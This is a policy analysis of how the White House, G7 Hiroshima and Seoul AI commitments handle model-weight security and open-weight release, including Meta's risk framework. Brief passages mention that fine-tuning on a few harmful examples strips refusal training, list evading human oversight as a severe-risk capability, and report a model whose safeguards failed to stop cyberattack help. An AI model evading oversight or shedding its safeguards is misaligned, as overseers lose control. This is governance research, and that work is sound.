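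The new scope clause mattered a lot for companies like IBM. The July clause would have excluded IBM's Granite 3.0 models under either interpretation, because they are small language models much less powerful than GPT-4. The September clause covers a Granite model if it is overall more powerful than IBM's previous best.

It mattered less to Stability AI because the July clause set the frontier for image generators at DALL-E 2, a 2022 model that newer systems soon overtook. If that frontier is treated as fixed, Stable Diffusion 3.5 would have been in scope under the July clause too.

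Under the two clauses, a company with modest models has duties each time it improves on its own best model, yet Meta may have had none for a model that competed with GPT-4o. The White House gave the smaller companies some flexibility in the September preamble by recognising that responsibilities differ with a company's role and that risk management depends on each system's capabilities. IBM could therefore reasonably spend less on protecting a small language model than OpenAI spends on protecting its most powerful one.

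The September clause can also leave some of a company's own models uncovered. Many developers train several sizes of a model at once and publish some or all of them. The largest is covered if it is the company's best model yet, but a smaller one may be weaker than last year's model and fall outside the clause. The company would then have no duty under commitment 3 to protect the smaller model's weights, even before publication. This gap is minor when the smaller model is less dangerous, as it usually is.

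Like Meta, the September signatories remained free to publish any model, but they still had a business reason to guard their weights until release. Stability AI, for example, could lose licence income if somebody leaked a model before the company had attached its terms.

### Public evidence that signatories secured their weights

Wang and colleagues checked whether the sixteen signatories had published evidence of keeping their promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, three of them on weight security, and collected documents that the companies released by 31 December 2024. They did not use leaks, press reports or outside analysis. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and test. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

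The companies averaged 17% on weight security, the lowest of the eight commitments, and about 53% across all 30 tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each passed two of the three tests on weights, and Amazon and Google each passed one. The other eleven companies, including Meta and the four September signatories that publish weights, passed none. Only Anthropic showed that it had an insider-threat programme.

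The paper also gives a different average, 22.9%, in its discussion of results. The version that Wang and colleagues published in the proceedings of a 2025 conference still contains both this figure and 17%. The averages differ because the paper scores Palantir, which to the researchers' knowledge did not develop frontier models, in two ways. The detailed tables give Palantir all three points by default, which produces 22.9%, but the list of eleven companies that scored zero includes Palantir, which produces 17%. Without Palantir, the average for the remaining fifteen companies is 18%, and ten of them scored zero. Meta's score is zero in each case.

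Meta was the only member of the Frontier Model Forum to score zero on weight security, though it passed 20 of the 30 tests, the same number as Amazon. The forum is an industry association for frontier safety, and its six members had the six highest overall scores. Ee and O'Brien had noted Meta's absence when four other companies launched the forum in July 2023, and Meta joined in May 2024.

Wang and colleagues based Meta's zero on its submission to the UK summit, in which they found no specific description of security for Llama model weights. They concluded that Meta had stated an intention to address insider threats but had not shown that it had acted on it. This fits the passage written in the future tense, but they overlooked Meta's statement that insider-threat programmes already supported the environments in which it trained and evaluated models. The researchers' published criterion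 covers such programmes "in relation to their models or AI services", and they gave Anthropic the point because a policy document indicated that a programme existed. Meta had a fair claim to one point out of three, which would have put it level with Google and Amazon.

Some other scores are also debatable. Cohere said that only authorised employees who needed access for their role could reach its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools. Wang and colleagues gave it no point, because protecting infrastructure is not the same as protecting weights. They gave Google the point for limiting access to staff with a business need, although the source they list is a document about Google's production services in general. IBM and Nvidia sell security services to customers, but neither clearly stated that it used them to protect its own models. The researchers found nothing relevant for Stability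 AI. Since each test is worth a third of a company's score, a few different judgements would change the ranking, but not the general finding that companies publish very little about how they protect weights.

A score of zero therefore means that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence, not that the company neglected security. The White House asked for public reports only under commitment 6, on capabilities and risks, so a company could comply fully with commitment 3 and publish nothing about it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies also have good reasons to keep security details from attackers, but argue that most could disclose more without harm, because at least one company had done so for each of the three tests. They recommend that future commitments require something like a report from each company after six months on what it has done to keep each promise.

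Open-weight companies published much more about their models' abilities and risks than about how they had secured the weights. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024:

| Company | Model | Weight security | Red-teaming | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 3.3 | 0% | 67% | 71% |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | 0% | 67% | 86% |
| IBM | Granite 3.0 | 0% | 0% | 86% |
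| Cohere | Command R+ | 0% | 33% | 71% |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0% | 33% | 57% |
| Average of all sixteen | | 17% or 23% | 35% | 64% |

Four of the five companies scored above average on public reporting, but the reports had important gaps. Meta's documentation for Llama 3.3 covered tests on cybersecurity, child safety and weapons of mass destruction, but it described the methods of adversarial testing without the results, which would have helped outsiders judge whether Meta had good grounds for releasing the weights. Wang and colleagues also found no evidence that Meta had red-teamed its models for self-replication or the effects of tool use, both listed in commitment 1.

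The choice of flagship models is a problem for the weight security scores because commitment 3 does not cover released weights, and by the end of 2024 anyone could download the weights of all five models in the table. The relevant evidence would be how the companies protected those weights before release, or how they were protecting the next models in training. Some of the zeros may also reflect that a company that publishes its best model every few months has less reason to describe its security publicly than one whose business depends on keeping weights private.

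The study is not good evidence that publishing weights leads to poor security. Adobe and Inflection kept the weights of their flagship models private and also scored zero. Microsoft passed two of the three tests although its designated flagship, Phi-4, is an open-weight model. The evidence for Microsoft came from a general description of its security controls it prepared for the 2023 UK summit, before Phi-4 existed.

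None of the 30 tests concerned the decision to publish weights, so Meta neither lost nor earned points for letting anyone download Llama 3.3. The researchers accepted in their notes on Stability AI that its open releases help others do safety research, but they gave the company no credit for advancing that research itself.

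## The Hiroshima code of conduct: broader security wording, no rule on release

Companies that signed the White House commitments promised to protect only the unreleased weights of certain new models. On 30 October 2023, the G7 governments published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which has broader wording. The sixth of its eleven actions for developers includes a sentence about limiting access to the weights of advanced AI systems in general, with no exception for released weights. Taken literally, that sentence is hard to reconcile with publishing such weights at all.

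### Guidance addressed to developers

The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process at its May 2023 summit in response to the rapid spread of generative AI, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the Brookings Institution. The process produced a short set of guiding principles and a more detailed code of conduct.

The Hiroshima code is voluntary guidance that governments wrote for developers, whereas the White House commitments were promises by named companies. The code has no signatories, although organisations may endorse it. Most of its instructions use "should". A few passages use "organizations commit", which is closer to a pledge, but the G7 attached no penalty to any of them. The G7 presented the code as something to follow while governments worked on "more enduring and/or detailed" rules.

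The code is for companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies that develop "the most advanced AI systems". The G7 did not list any models, compare them with an industry frontier or exclude existing ones, so the code covers GPT-4, which the American commitments left out. But the code provides no way to decide whether "most advanced" includes models weaker than GPT-4, such as Llama 2, which was one of the strongest open-weight models of October 2023.

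### What action 6 covers

Under action 6, developers should "invest in and implement robust security controls" throughout a system's life. The White House heading used only "invest in", so a company that spent money on security without putting controls in place could meet that heading but would fall short of the code. Three passages in action 6 mention weights, and they differ in force and in which weights they cover.

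| Passage in action 6 | Force | Weights covered |
|---|---|---|
| List of possible security controls | "may include" | Model weights in general |
| Secure storage and use | "should" | "the model weights of advanced AI systems" |
| Insider-threat detection | "for example" | "proprietary and unreleased model weights" |

The important passage covers storage. Developers should have measures that require people to store and work with weights in "an appropriately secure environment with limited access", to reduce the risks of "unsanctioned release" and unauthorised access.

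Much of this wording matches commitment 3 of the White House text, which the G7's drafters had evidently read. In the White House text, the sentence on storage follows one about unreleased weights and so applies to those weights. The G7 moved the phrase about unreleased weights to the end of action 6, so the storage sentence had to specify what it covered. The drafters may have dropped the word "unreleased" in this rearrangement without intending to widen the rule, though no public account of the drafting confirms this.

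The storage sentence is also missing from the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, on which the code builds. Principle 6 contains only the heading and the list of controls that security "may include", so the firmer sentence about weights was added when the G7 expanded the principles into the code.

### Can a developer follow action 6 and publish weights?

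On a strict reading, a developer that puts an advanced model's weights on Hugging Face goes against the code, because a file that anyone can download is not in an environment with limited access. The argument for this reading is that the storage sentence omits the word "unreleased", which the G7 used elsewhere in the same action, and lawyers often presume that drafters who use different words mean different things. The storage sentence also has its own "should", so the optional "may include" earlier in the action doesn't soften it. And the G7 wanted developers to apply the code at every stage of a system's life, including deployment and use.

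The stated purpose of the sentence, however, suggests that it does not bar open release. As in the White House text, "unsanctioned release" implies that the developer may sanction a release. People who download published weights under the developer's licence are also authorised to access them. Once a developer has approved publication, limiting access no longer reduces either of the two risks the G7 named. Some people may download the weights in breach of the licence, but guarding the developer's own copy would not stop them.

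Other phrases give weaker support to the view that publication is allowed. The G7 asked developers to carry out all eleven actions in a way "commensurate to the risks", which lets them protect a harmless model lightly. But for a very dangerous model, proportionate protection could mean never publishing the weights. The words "may include" support this view even less, because they belong to a different sentence.

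The strict reading would turn the passage into a general ban on publishing the weights of advanced models. This would have been the code's most consequential instruction, affecting companies, universities and public research bodies. The G7 is also unlikely to have put such a rule in the middle of a passage about cybersecurity without mentioning publication or open-source AI.

The G7's later conduct fits this view. In May 2026 its digital ministers issued a non-binding statement on AI openness that credited open models with great benefits for research and economic growth (G7, 2026). The ministers proposed the label "open weights" for models under an unrestricted open-source licence and "weights available" for those whose licence limits their use, as Llama's does. They also said that openness should be assessed in light of dual-use concerns and security vulnerabilities, but did not say when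 a developer should keep weights private. A statement made two and a half years later cannot settle what the code meant in 2023, but it would be odd for governments to propose labels for a practice they had asked every leading developer to avoid.

The text therefore supports the permissive reading better. The strict reading treats one missing word as significant, but it turns a measure against leaks and theft into a limit on what developers may choose to do.

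The wider wording still has some effect. Under the White House text, a lawyer could argue that putting a model on sale "releases" it and ends the duty to guard its weights. The storage sentence rules out that argument, because a closed model's weights remain the weights of an advanced AI system after customers start using it. The sentence also covers weights that a developer has shared with selected partners, as Meta did with the original LLaMA. If a partner leaks them, the release is unsanctioned, even if the developer had already "released" the model in some narrower sense.

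### "Not acceptable" risks and testing before deployment

If action 6 permits publication, any limit on it must come from elsewhere in the code, and the strongest candidate is in the preamble. There the G7 told organisations not to build or deploy advanced AI in ways that help terrorists, encourage crime or create "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights, and called doing so "not acceptable". The White House commitments contain nothing this firm.

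The sentence covers how AI is developed and deployed, which fits open-weight release fairly well because a model that is acceptable on a developer's server, behind filters and monitoring, might be unacceptable as a download. The code does not define "deploy", but publishing weights for anyone to run would normally count as deployment.

A developer still could not use the sentence to decide whether to publish, because the G7 did not explain how large a "substantial" risk is, how to measure one, or what to compare it with. Suppose a model gives some help with planning a cyberattack, and an older open-weight model already gives nearly as much. The developer could argue that publication adds little danger, while a critic could count all the harm the new model might do. Both could cite the preamble. The developer would settle the question alone, because the code gives no outside body a role in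 the decision.

The code's wording on crime is also looser than that of the guiding principles. In the principles, the G7 warned against systems that "enable criminal misuse", but in the code it changed this to "promote criminal misuse". Publishing the weights of a capable model can easily enable crime, but could rarely be fairly described as promoting it. The change may be accidental, since both texts keep the phrase "facilitate terrorism".

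Under Action 1, developers should test their systems at several points, "in particular before deployment and placement on the market", using both their own staff and independent outsiders. The G7's list of risks largely matches the White House one, but adds risks such as nuclear weapons, models that train other models, and events that set off a chain reaction affecting a whole city or field of activity.

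Developers should use the tests to inform how they address risks, with the aim that systems do not pose "unreasonable risks". The preamble uses a different standard, "substantial risks", and the G7 defined neither. No test result obliges a developer to hold a model back. The developer should apply "appropriate mitigation", and it decides what is appropriate.

Mitigating risk is harder with open weights because users can train safeguards away. A developer might find that its model gives useful advice on making a pathogen, train it to refuse such questions, test it again and conclude that the remaining risk is reasonable. That conclusion could be right while the model stays on the developer's server, but not once the weights are released. The G7 did not ask developers to test a version of the model without its safeguards, though OpenAI later ran such tests before publishing gpt-oss. Under action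 2, developers should also watch for misuse after deployment and respond to it, which is hard to do with an open-weight model.

A usable release condition would tie the decision to specific evidence. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach, in which a developer's freedom to publish would depend on demonstrated safety and the risks of the particular context. The code includes some of what such a rule would need, including tests and a list of dangers, but it sets no level of risk at which a developer should withhold a model. Companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 to set such levels themselves.

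### What companies told the OECD about their weights

The G7 committed to developing ways to monitor the code, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) built a reporting framework for it, which launched in February 2025. Participating organisations answer 39 questions, and the OECD publishes their answers in full. Bogen and colleagues counted 24 reports, ranging from 9 to 60 pages, as of late November 2025.

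One five-part question in the OECD's questionnaire covers information security. In the part on weights, the OECD asks how an organisation keeps weights in "an appropriately secure environment", and it cites limiting access to "proprietary and unreleased model weights" as an example of protecting trade secrets. The questionnaire repeats both phrases from action 6 without explaining how they relate. None of its 39 questions is about how an organisation decides whether to publish weights.

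AI21, an Israeli developer that publishes some of its model weights, wrote in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it had recently released a language model "as open source to advance model architecture". On security, it said it worked closely with its "hyper-scaler partners", meaning large cloud providers, to ensure the physical and cyber security of "our models and model weights". AI21 did not describe who could reach the weights or confirm that it had an insider-threat programme, although it mentioned regular audits of "insider usage" in its next answer. It also did not distinguish published weights from private ones, so readers cannot tell which ones the cloud providers were protecting.

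Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its Claude models private, wrote even less. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers all five parts in one sentence, which refers readers to the company's Transparency Hub, a web page on its voluntary commitments. One of the sections it names is "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards". Anthropic has since revised the page, so the 2025 reference now leads to a different answer from the original one. The equivalent section in the July 2026 version is called "Cybersecurity Safeguards" and does not mention insiders. A neighbouring section describes two-party controls on models, checks on each user's access and multifactor login.

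The open-weight developer and the closed one look equally vague in these two reports, but the reports are weak evidence of their actual security. Anthropic had published more elsewhere, enough to pass two of the three tests on weights that Wang and colleagues applied to the White House signatories.

OpenAI gave a much fuller answer in April 2025, when its leading models were all closed. According to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company "treats unreleased model weights as core intellectual property", gives access only to people whose roles require it and has a dedicated insider-threat team. It also listed encryption, real-time monitoring and physical security at its data centres. The first two statements closely follow White House commitment 3, including the word "unreleased", although the question was about the G7 code, which is broader.

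In the same answer, OpenAI wrote that it handled model weights "exclusively within appropriately secured infrastructure", this time without limiting the statement to unreleased weights. Four months later it published gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can store on their own laptop or server. Few readers would conclude that OpenAI had broken its word, because they would assume the statement covered only weights the company wanted to keep private. The storage sentence in action 6 doesn't specify unreleased weights either, and common sense suggests reading it the same way.

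In a comment to the US government, Google (2024) wrote that it was one of the few companies to have released both leading closed models, such as Gemini, and open-weight models, such as the Gemma family. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the question on weights only for "our frontier models", which Google said it developed, trained and stored on its own infrastructure. It added that a team monitored its systems around the clock and that some staff dealt specifically with insider threats. The answer does not mention Gemma or how Google protects a Gemma model before publication.

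The framework's format contributes to these gaps. Bogen and colleagues found that 13 of the 24 organisations described company-wide practices, 10 mixed these with details of particular models, and only one focused on models. A company-wide answer does not suit weight security at a firm like Google, which must keep some weights secret indefinitely and others only until release. About a third of the reports also relied heavily on links to other documents.

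Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff checked that an organisation was eligible, had answered every question and had supplied working links, but they did not assess the substance of its answers. The OECD could remove an organisation from its public list for giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its report. Being on the list did not certify that an organisation complied with the code.

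Version 2.0 of the framework followed on 28 May 2026, with separate questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI. The OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report under it, including Cohere and the French company Mistral AI, which both publish weights. By late November 2026 the OECD had posted a new report from Cohere but none from Mistral. Meta was on neither the list of pledges nor the list of reports.

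## The Seoul commitments: unreleased weights and self-set risk thresholds

In the Hiroshima code, the G7 called "substantial risks" unacceptable but did not explain how large a risk had to be to count as substantial. In May 2024, at a summit hosted by the UK and South Korea, sixteen companies accepted the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. They agreed to set their own risk thresholds and to publish safety frameworks explaining them. Their promise to secure weights is shorter than White House commitment 3 and mentions only unreleased weights.

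### The two passages on weights

In the Seoul text, the companies commit to eight "current best practices" in frontier AI safety, which cover the same subjects as the eight White House commitments, in the same order. The item on security repeats the White House heading about "proprietary and unreleased model weights" but omits the details under it. The Seoul text doesn't limit access to staff whose jobs require it, call for secure storage or mention "unsanctioned release". Nine of the sixteen companies had already accepted those details by signing the White House commitments, but the other seven, including Mistral AI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, had not.

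Weights are mentioned a second time in paragraph III, where companies promise to explain how they will choose and apply mitigations that keep risks within their thresholds. The two examples given are changing how a system behaves and "implementing robust security controls for unreleased model weights". The second example combines the word "unreleased" from the White House commitments with a phrase from action 6 of the Hiroshima code. The Seoul commitments build on both earlier texts, according to the UK government's press release announcing them, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

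Under paragraph III of the Seoul text, security has to be good enough to keep risk below a threshold, so a more dangerous model needs stronger protection. Commitment 3 had instead tied security to each company's own protection of its trade secrets.

The link also matters for closed models that customers already use. If theft of such a model would create an intolerable risk, paragraphs III and IV require the company to prevent it. This applies even if a lawyer argues, as one could with the White House text, that the model is "released" and so not covered by the reference to unreleased weights, because security for unreleased weights is only an example of a mitigation.

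### From testing to a promise not to deploy

The White House commitments required tests and reports but did not make publication depend on the results, whereas the first four paragraphs of the Seoul text connect test results to a decision.

Companies promise in paragraph I to assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before they deploy it. They should consider what the model can do, the context, and how well their mitigations reduce the risks of "foreseeable use and misuse". They promise in paragraph II to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to monitor how close each model comes. They should explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. Paragraph III covers the mitigations.

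The promise that drew most attention is in Paragraph IV, where companies commit "not to develop or deploy" a model if no mitigation can bring its risks below the thresholds. The preceding sentence requires companies to have processes under which they continue developing and deploying a model only if they judge that the remaining risks would stay below the thresholds. This also covers a model that could meet the thresholds with another safeguard, which must wait until the company adds it.

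If publishing weights counts as deployment, a company that has set a threshold for help with biological weapons can no longer test a model, report the results, and then publish the weights regardless of those results.

### Does publishing weights count as deploying?

The Seoul text does not define "deploy". The best evidence of what its hosts meant is the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to companies' safety policies published seven months before the Seoul summit. It lists stages of deployment, from use inside a company, through public access by API (an interface through which other software sends requests to a model), to "irreversible deployment", such as open-sourcing a model. The guide also treats the choice between an API and open-sourcing as part of deciding how to deploy.

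The Seoul text probably draws on this guide. The two documents define frontier AI in nearly identical terms, and both combine risk thresholds, mitigations tied to those thresholds and an assessment of the remaining risk. But the guide was not government policy, and the Seoul text does not refer to it, so the guide shows how the hosts used the word but does not settle its meaning for the companies.

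Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, described the promise in similar terms the day after companies signed it. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, she said that companies were establishing thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models". Meta had the most to gain from a narrow definition of "deploy", but its *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) presents the company's safety framework as covering "model-release decisions", in line with its Seoul commitment.

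The opposing argument is that a developer releases a model and whoever runs it deploys it. Nick Clegg of Meta used "deploy" this way in the press release announcing the commitments, when he said that Meta's safety tools helped developers using its models "deploy them safely". Meta's framework (2025) also mentions "developing, deploying, and open sourcing" as if they were three activities. The Seoul text calls weights "unreleased", so its drafters could have written "release" in paragraph IV if they had meant it.

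This argument would absurdly leave a company that judged a model too dangerous to offer through its own monitored servers free to give the same model to everyone without monitoring. Clegg's usage also fits the broader meaning, because a developer can deploy a model by publishing it and a customer can deploy it again in a product. The broader meaning is better, so paragraph IV covers open-weight release.

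### What this means for safeguards

If publication is deployment, the Seoul text has consequences that it does not spell out:

1. A company may publish a frontier model's weights only if it judges that the remaining risk is below its threshold.
2. The remaining risk depends on how well mitigations work against foreseeable misuse.
3. It is foreseeable that some people will run a published model without the developer's filters, and that some will retrain it to remove its refusals.
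4. The company therefore cannot count a safeguard that works only on its own servers, and should count refusal training only as far as it would survive an attack.

The UK guide had already advised companies to plan for users who remove safeguards from open-source models. More recent evidence suggests that developers can rely little on those safeguards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Zhipu.ai (now Z.AI) wrote with the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, notes that a small number of harmful training examples can undo safety training. An attacker can prompt the model to write these examples instead of collecting them. The framework concludes that estimates of remaining risk are more uncertain for open-weight models and that developers should report this uncertainty. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include open-weight and closed developers, also accepts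 that a mitigation's effectiveness may depend on how a company makes its model available.

The same model can therefore be below a company's risk threshold when it runs on the company's servers and above it when anyone can download the weights. The company would then have to cancel only the open release, not the model, because keeping the weights private is itself a mitigation.

Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in 2026 shows how a company can make these decisions separately. Z.AI said it was concerned about dual-use risks, because the model's abilities could serve both harmful and legitimate purposes. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model under controlled conditions, then widened access and offered an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This follows the UK guide's recommendation to use reversible forms of deployment before irreversible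 ones. The Seoul text doesn't require any particular order.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

The strictness of the promise in paragraph IV depends on the risk threshold, which each company sets for itself. The Seoul text lets companies define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the context of deployment or other factors. Companies should take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but no outside body has to approve the thresholds. A company could set its threshold so high that no model it plans to build would reach it.

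In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), 27 countries and the European Union planned to identify shared risk thresholds but did not set any. They aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They gave examples of capabilities that could pose severe risks, such as meaningfully helping non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. Two years later, according to the framework by Z.AI and Concordia AI, a United Nations scientific panel still considered shared thresholds an urgent need.

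Even a clear threshold may be set at the wrong level. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) observes that companies were increasingly defining thresholds by what a model can do, and that it was unclear whether such thresholds kept risk at an acceptable level. A company that applies the same capability threshold to open and closed models could satisfy the Seoul text while taking a much larger risk with the open ones, so the framework by Z.AI and Concordia AI recommends lower thresholds for open-weight models.

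The Seoul text limits vagueness by stating that it should be "possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Companies have not always met that standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for promising to continue development and deployment "in a safe manner" without defining the phrase precisely.

Some companies published no thresholds. They had promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty companies that had signed by then had not. The eight included all three Chinese signatories, each of which publishes model weights. A company without a framework has broken its promise to publish one, but without a published threshold, outsiders cannot show that it has deployed a model above it.

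### Which models count as frontier AI

The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The White House's July 2023 clause was narrower because it covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier, not those that matched it.

The difference matters for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released two months after signing in Seoul. The Seoul definition covers this model, which rivaled the best closed models, but it is doubtful that the July 2023 clause did. Meta had therefore promised to assess the model's risks, including foreseeable misuse, before releasing it. Meta did not have to publish its thresholds until the Paris summit, and it published its framework in February 2025.

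The definition is harder to apply to models slightly behind the best. It does not specify how close a model must be to "match" the most advanced ones, whether it must match them in everything, or the date of the comparison. The UK guide's definition referred to "today's most advanced models", while the Seoul text has only "the most advanced models". Since the Seoul text names no specific models for comparison, the more natural reading is that the frontier moves as more advanced models appear.

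If the definition of frontier AI moves with the most advanced models, most open-weight models fall outside it most of the time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. An open-weight developer could still apply the commitments to models outside the definition, but the text does not require it.

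### An open-weight model slightly behind the frontier

Suppose a signatory plans to publish a model about five months behind the best closed ones, and its tests show the model gives real help with attacks on company networks.

Something close to this happened in June 2026, when Z.AI released GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared it with closed models on 70 short tasks, where it performed about as well as the most capable models from four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 completed about eleven steps, getting as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected company. It is also unknown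 whether the model exceeded any reasonable risk threshold.

If the developer in the example treats its model as frontier AI, the first four paragraphs apply as follows:

| Paragraph | Before the developer publishes the weights | After it publishes them |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assessment | It tests what attackers could do with the model, including without filters and refusals | It continues to assess risk, but cannot see how most people use the model |
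| II. Thresholds | It compares the help the model gives attackers with its own threshold | It can learn that the model is over the threshold, but cannot recall it |
| III. Mitigations | It adds protections that last after release and guards the weights from theft | Guarding its own copy no longer limits access |
| IV. Decision | It keeps the weights private if the remaining risk is too high | The decision is irreversible |

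If the developer decides that a model five months behind does not "match" the most advanced ones, none of these paragraphs applies. The best-practice item on unreleased weights probably doesn't apply either, because the whole list of best practices concerns frontier AI safety. The developer could then publish the model without assessing it and still keep its Seoul commitments, even if the model greatly helped attackers.

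Exempting weaker models makes sense when they are less dangerous, as many are. But the example model's ability to attack networks does not decline when a competitor releases a better model. The closed models that had the same ability five months earlier came with monitoring and the power to ban users. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare before an ability becomes available without such safeguards. The first open-weight model with a dangerous ability can therefore be the release that matters most for misuse, and the Seoul definition may exclude it because closed models have become more capable by then.

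A reasonable counterargument is that a model behind the frontier could pass a developer's risk threshold even if the commitments covered it. The developer might set that threshold by marginal risk, the extra danger that publication adds to what existing models and tools already allow. But the comparison would have to include the safeguards on existing closed models, and making it requires an assessment, which the Seoul definition lets the developer skip for such a model.

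The framework by Z.AI and Concordia AI has a wider scope than the Seoul text. It covers open-weight models whose abilities in risky areas "approach or match" the frontier, and recommends lighter measures for models well below it. The framework would cover the example model because its ability in one dangerous area is near the frontier, even if its other abilities lag.

A wider definition would still apply only to companies that signed. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two leading Chinese open-weight developers, have not signed. Moonshot's Kimi K3 later outperformed GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American evaluation of offensive cyber abilities, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

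### Signatories that publish weights

Four more companies joined shortly before the Paris summit. MLex (2025) named them as Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI, which specialises in open models. At least fourteen of the twenty signatories have published the weights of a language model, and some did so only after signing.

| Signatory | Joined | Example of a model with published weights |
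|---|---|---|
| Meta | May 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B |
| Mistral AI | May 2024 | Mistral 7B |
| Technology Innovation Institute | May 2024 | Falcon 40B |
| Zhipu.ai | May 2024 | GLM-5.2 |
| xAI | May 2024 | Grok-1 |
| IBM | May 2024 | Granite 3.0 |
| Cohere | May 2024 | Command R+, for non-commercial use |
| G42 | May 2024 | Jais, developed with partners |
| Google | May 2024 | Gemma |
| Microsoft | May 2024 | Phi-4 |
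| OpenAI | May 2024 | gpt-oss-120b |
| Nvidia | February 2025 | Nemotron-4 340B |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | MiniMax-01 |
| 01.AI | February 2025 | Yi-34B |

These companies publish weights to very different extents. Google and OpenAI have kept their strongest models closed and published weaker ones, while Meta published its leading Llama models. In the press release that announced the Seoul commitments, the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in Abu Dhabi, said it was committed to open-sourcing its language models. Meta's Nick Clegg praised Llama 3 in the same release and argued that "democratizing access" to AI was essential. Anthropic, which does not publish its models' weights, also welcomed the commitments.

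The text could suit both closed and open-weight developers because it limits how much risk a company may create without endorsing or prohibiting any method of release. A closed developer gave up nothing by accepting that published models need safeguards that survive publication. An open-weight developer could keep publishing as long as its own assessment put each model below its own threshold, so the promise would not restrict it until it built a model it considered too dangerous. Limiting the security example to unreleased weights also avoided a conflict with open release. This explanation is based on the wording and the companies' known practices, since the governments published no account of the negotiations.

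Although they warned that nobody can recall an open-source model, the British hosts had also said in their 2023 guide that the benefits for researchers, including those working on safety, might sometimes outweigh the risks.

The commitments still had an effect on at least one open-weight developer. In 2023 Meta had told the UK government that some models were unsuitable for open release, without saying which. Its 2025 framework sets thresholds above which it will not release a model. *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), a commentary by the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, welcomed the admission that some models may be too dangerous to release. It also pointed out that publishing the framework was not entirely Meta's choice, because the company had promised in Seoul to identify such thresholds.

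## How signatories' own safety frameworks decide whether to publish weights

The Seoul commitments left each company to decide which models are too dangerous to deploy, so any rule on publishing weights has to come from the company's own safety framework. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. It was then publishing the weights of its leading models, so a strict rule would have restricted its own practice. In April 2026 Meta replaced the framework and launched Muse Spark, a leading model whose weights it kept private.

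### Moderate, high and critical risk

Meta's 2025 framework, version 1.1, covers only catastrophic outcomes. It lists six, three involving cyberattacks or fraud and three involving chemical or biological weapons. They include a fully automated break-in at a well-defended company and the spread of known weapons to people with little or moderate skill. Meta included an outcome only if it was plausible, catastrophic, impossible to bring about with existing tools, and either immediate or beyond remedy.

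For each outcome, Meta wrote one or more "threat scenarios", each describing an essential part of the path to the catastrophe. It then assigns a model to one of three levels according to how much the model would help someone carry out a scenario.

| Level | What the model does | Security | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Gives no significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Depends on how Meta releases the model | Release |
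| High | Gives significant uplift, but does not enable anyone to carry out a scenario | Access for a core research team only; protection against hacking and theft | Do not release; add mitigations to bring the risk down to moderate |
| Critical | Uniquely enables at least one scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Access for a small number of experts; protection as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable | Stop development |

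This table combines a security pledge with a release condition. If Meta finds significant uplift, the framework requires it to restrict access to the weights and not publish them until it has reduced the risk. The White House commitments have no such release condition, so Meta could find a model dangerous, secure its weights and then publish them.

Meta qualified its security promise for critical models with the words "technically feasible and commercially practicable", but attached no such limit to its promise for high-risk models. Meta may have been admitting that nobody can reliably keep out the most capable states, which would want a critical model most. Even so, the commercial limit applies only to the models whose theft would do the most harm.

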